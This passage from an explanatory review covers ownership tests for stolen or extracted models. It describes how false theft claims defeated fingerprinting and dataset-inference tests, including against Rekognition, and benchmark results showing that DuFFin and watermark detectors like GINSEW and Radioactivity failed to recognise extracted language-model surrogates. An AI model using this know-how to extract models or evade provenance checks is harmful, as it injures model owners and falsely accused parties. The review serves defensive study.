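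A judge also needs a threshold for how many answers must match. Liu, Zhang and colleagues consider one halfway between the scores of independent models and those of real copies. With this threshold, false claims succeeded on all six tests on every dataset. They also succeeded against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face analysis service, even though the researchers did not know its training data or architecture. On the five tests that count matching answers, about 68% of Rekognition's answers matched, which was above the thresholds of 3% to 56%. The sixth test, dataset inference, found no sign that Rekognition had trained on the accuser's data when it was run honestly, with a normalised effect of 0. When it was run dishonestly, the effect was 99.9 out of 100.

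A judge can guard against false claims by training several independent models and running the accuser's inputs on those too. If the test also flags these models as stolen, its result is not evidence of theft. A judge could instead generate the inputs, but this does not help with dataset inference, because an accuser can manipulate the training data beforehand. *FIT-Print* (2025) demonstrates false claims against three other tests of this kind and proposes a verification method meant to resist them.

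Tests with exact p-values also need safeguards. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee holds if the accuser's model came from ordinary training, and Kuditipudi and colleagues' holds if the training order is genuine. A judge who doubts the accuser would want dated records of the training and its order, because a tiny p-value can rule out coincidence but not fabrication.

### Tests on extracted language models

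Extracted language models are the hardest case, because they usually start from someone else's weights and learn only from text. In their benchmark comparing extraction attacks, Liu, Zhao and colleagues also tested two ways of recognising the resulting surrogates, using the benchmark's Qwen pair and 1,000 queries per surrogate.

The first method, DuFFin, tests lineage by treating high agreement with the target on a fixed set of questions as a sign of descent. Liu, Zhao and colleagues used it on the 508 multiple-choice questions described earlier to compare three extracted models with four controls that had not learned from the target's answers. An extracted model scored higher than a control in only 2 of 12 pairings (AUC 0.167).

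That is worse than guessing, but seven models are very few. If DuFFin ranked them at random, it would do this badly or worse about 11% of the time. The task was also difficult because three of the four controls, including the one with the highest score, came from the target's own developer and may share training data or methods with the target. And SeqKD and SODA had not brought their surrogates any closer to the target, so there was little resemblance for such a test to find. The result confirms that similar answers are poor evidence of descent, but it is less informative about surrogates that learned a lot from their target.

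The second method hides a signal in the target's answers and then looks for it in the surrogate. The benchmark tested three versions, each on surrogates from three attacks, and compared surrogates trained on marked answers with others trained on ordinary ones. One version, ADFP, found no meaningful signal in any surrogate. The results for the other two were:

| Attack | GINSEW signal (× 10⁻²⁰), ordinary answers | GINSEW signal (× 10⁻²⁰), marked answers | Radioactivity p-value, ordinary answers | Radioactivity p-value, marked answers |
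|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 1.40 | 2.04 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| QEDKS | 0.06 | 1.49 | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| SODA | 2.80 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

If the marks had survived training, marked answers would have clearly raised the GINSEW signal and clearly lowered the Radioactivity p-value. With SODA, the signal fell and the p-value rose. GINSEW did best with QEDKS, where the signal rose more than twentyfold, but only to about the level of a SeqKD surrogate trained without marked answers. No single threshold would therefore work for all three attacks.

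The Radioactivity result for QEDKS is more worrying for anyone accused on the basis of such a test. Even a surrogate trained on unmarked answers had a p-value of about 1 in 38 million. The marked surrogate had almost the same p-value, and an owner who tested only that model would have taken it as overwhelming proof that the mark had survived. Running the detector on models that cannot contain the mark would have exposed the error.

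The marks may have left so little trace because the benchmark used only 1,000 answers. Maini and colleagues extracted classifiers using a pool of up to 500,000 images, and report that a copy becomes easier to recognise the more its builder interacts with the target. The benchmark's failures therefore do not rule out detecting copies made in the largest campaigns against commercial language models, which have involved millions of exchanges.
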